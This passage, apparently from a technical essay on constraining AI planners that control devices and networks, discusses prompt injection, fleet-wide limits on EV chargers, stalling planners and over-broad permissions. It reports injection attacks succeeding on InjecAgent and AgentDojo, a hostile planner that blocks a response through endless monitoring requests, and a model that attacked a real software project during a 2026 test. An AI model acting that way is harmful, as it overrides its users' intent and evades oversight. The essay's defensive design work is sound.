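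Better reasoning can't replace the missing evidence. *Trident* makes this point about the request "Do what Jane's email says". *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) proves it for any faked context that looks the same as a real one, even if the agent chooses its actions partly at random.

### Many devices that each obey their limits

A local controller can have perfect information about its own device and none about the others. Suppose a company manages 10,000 car chargers or heaters, and each local controller lets its unit switch 5 kW on or off. If a central planner switches them all at once, the load on the grid changes by 50 MW, even though every unit stays within its limit.

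NESO, Britain's electricity system operator, warns that synchronized smart charging could cause a sudden change in demand of 1.7 to 3.6 GW, significantly more severe than the country's loss-of-supply incident of August 2019. At 5 kW each, that would take 340,000 to 720,000 chargers. Even without an attack, chargers can cause this by accident if they all wait for the same cheap tariff.

One remedy is to stagger the responses. The UK Government's *Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021* require chargers normally to wait a random time of up to 600 seconds before responding. For the 10,000 units, that turns a step of 50 MW into a rise of about 5 MW per minute. The final load is the same, and NESO expects that price-driven charging could still cause rapid changes of several gigawatts. The regulations also require that operators can raise or lower the maximum delay remotely. A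 planner with access to that setting could shorten the delay before giving its command, so the setting needs the same protection as the rest of the policy.

A shared limit restricts the combined effect directly. In Muruaga's design, each sub-agent inherits the budget that its parent has already used. This works along a chain of delegation, but devices act side by side, so they need one common count. A fleet controller, separate from the planner, could issue grants for at most 1,000 chargers a minute and refuse the rest until the next minute. It would have to count chargers switching off as well as on, because a sudden drop in load can also disturb the grid. For the same reason, the chargers shouldn't all stop at once if they lose contact with the controller. It would be better for each to finish its current charge or stop after a random delay.

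A limit on one fleet doesn't cover the combined load of several companies whose planners respond to the same price. The UK Government's *Large load controllers*, updated in March 2026, describes a plan to bring organizations that control 300 MW or more of smart appliances under the government's cybersecurity rules. Six separate 50 MW fleets would each fall below that threshold but could together switch 300 MW. All six would share the grid's frequency, which falls when demand exceeds supply. According to NESO, chargers don't currently adjust to changes in frequency. A charger that measured the frequency and reduced its load when the frequency fell would respond to the fleets' combined effect without relying on any planner.

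### Harm from refusing or waiting

A planner can also do harm by failing to act against a threat. On the network that Ahmad and colleagues built, a hostile planner could respond to an attack with endless requests to monitor traffic. Monitoring has an impact of 0, so the controller would have no basis for refusing them, and the attack would continue.

Schneider's analysis explains why refusal can't fix this. The rule "nobody waits forever" isn't a safety property, because at any moment the system could still respond later. Adding a maximum waiting time makes it one, because the rule is then broken at a definite moment. But *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) shows that a monitor that can only stop actions still can't enforce it. Such a monitor can enforce a ban on logins for three time units after a failure by blocking logins. It can't enforce a rule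 that requires a delivery within three time units of a request, because it can't stop time from passing and has nothing to block if no delivery comes.

A controller therefore needs some power to act when the planner doesn't. In runtime assurance, the backup provides that power. In the payment system, a timer outside the planner could alert a person if an invoice is two days from its due date and no proposal has arrived. For the network, the designers could authorize a fixed response if a severe threat lasts more than a few seconds.

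Any automatic response gives an attacker something to trigger, as with Al-Eryani's backup. But refusing to act can also do harm, as when silenced sensors lead Ahmad and colleagues' controller to block a needed isolation. Designers have to weigh the harm of acting needlessly against the harm of failing to act in each case. Needlessly slowing a routine sensor does little damage, so a timer can do it. Cutting off a medical device could be worse than the attack, so that decision should go to a person who is available at all hours.

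### Permissions wider than anyone intended

A single permitted action can be harmful by itself. In Muruaga's tests on InjecAgent, 60.4% of the attacks that aimed at direct harm still succeeded, because they needed only one action that the agent was allowed to take. On AgentDojo, 18 attacks got through, and 14 of them used the same type of action as the user's real task, such as creating a calendar event. The permission covered every action of that type, including ones the user hadn't asked for.

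Broad access to the outside world carries the same risk. In July 2026, for example, a model with internet access attacked a real software project during a UK AI Security Institute test.

Permissions can also grow after the first review. Zhan and colleagues asked their six model configurations to make the door policy more convenient, for example by removing the check for vacation mode. The models wrote a valid, looser policy in all 12 trials. A separate program compared each new policy with the old one and rejected every loosening, so that only the lock's owner could approve it. This comparison prevents permissions from growing without the owner's approval, but it doesn't detect a policy that was too broad from the start.

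*Tether* can look for that mistake before the agent runs. The policy's owner describes a bad state, such as secret data in the agent's context. A program then tries to prove that no sequence of permitted actions, however long, can lead to that state, or searches for one that does. Any sequence it finds is a concrete example of a permission that is too wide, which is easier to understand than a page of rules. But the owner has to describe the bad state first, and some harms aren't a state of any single run. The calendar assistant could still reveal the interview by offering slot 11, even if it provably never sends an appointment's title.
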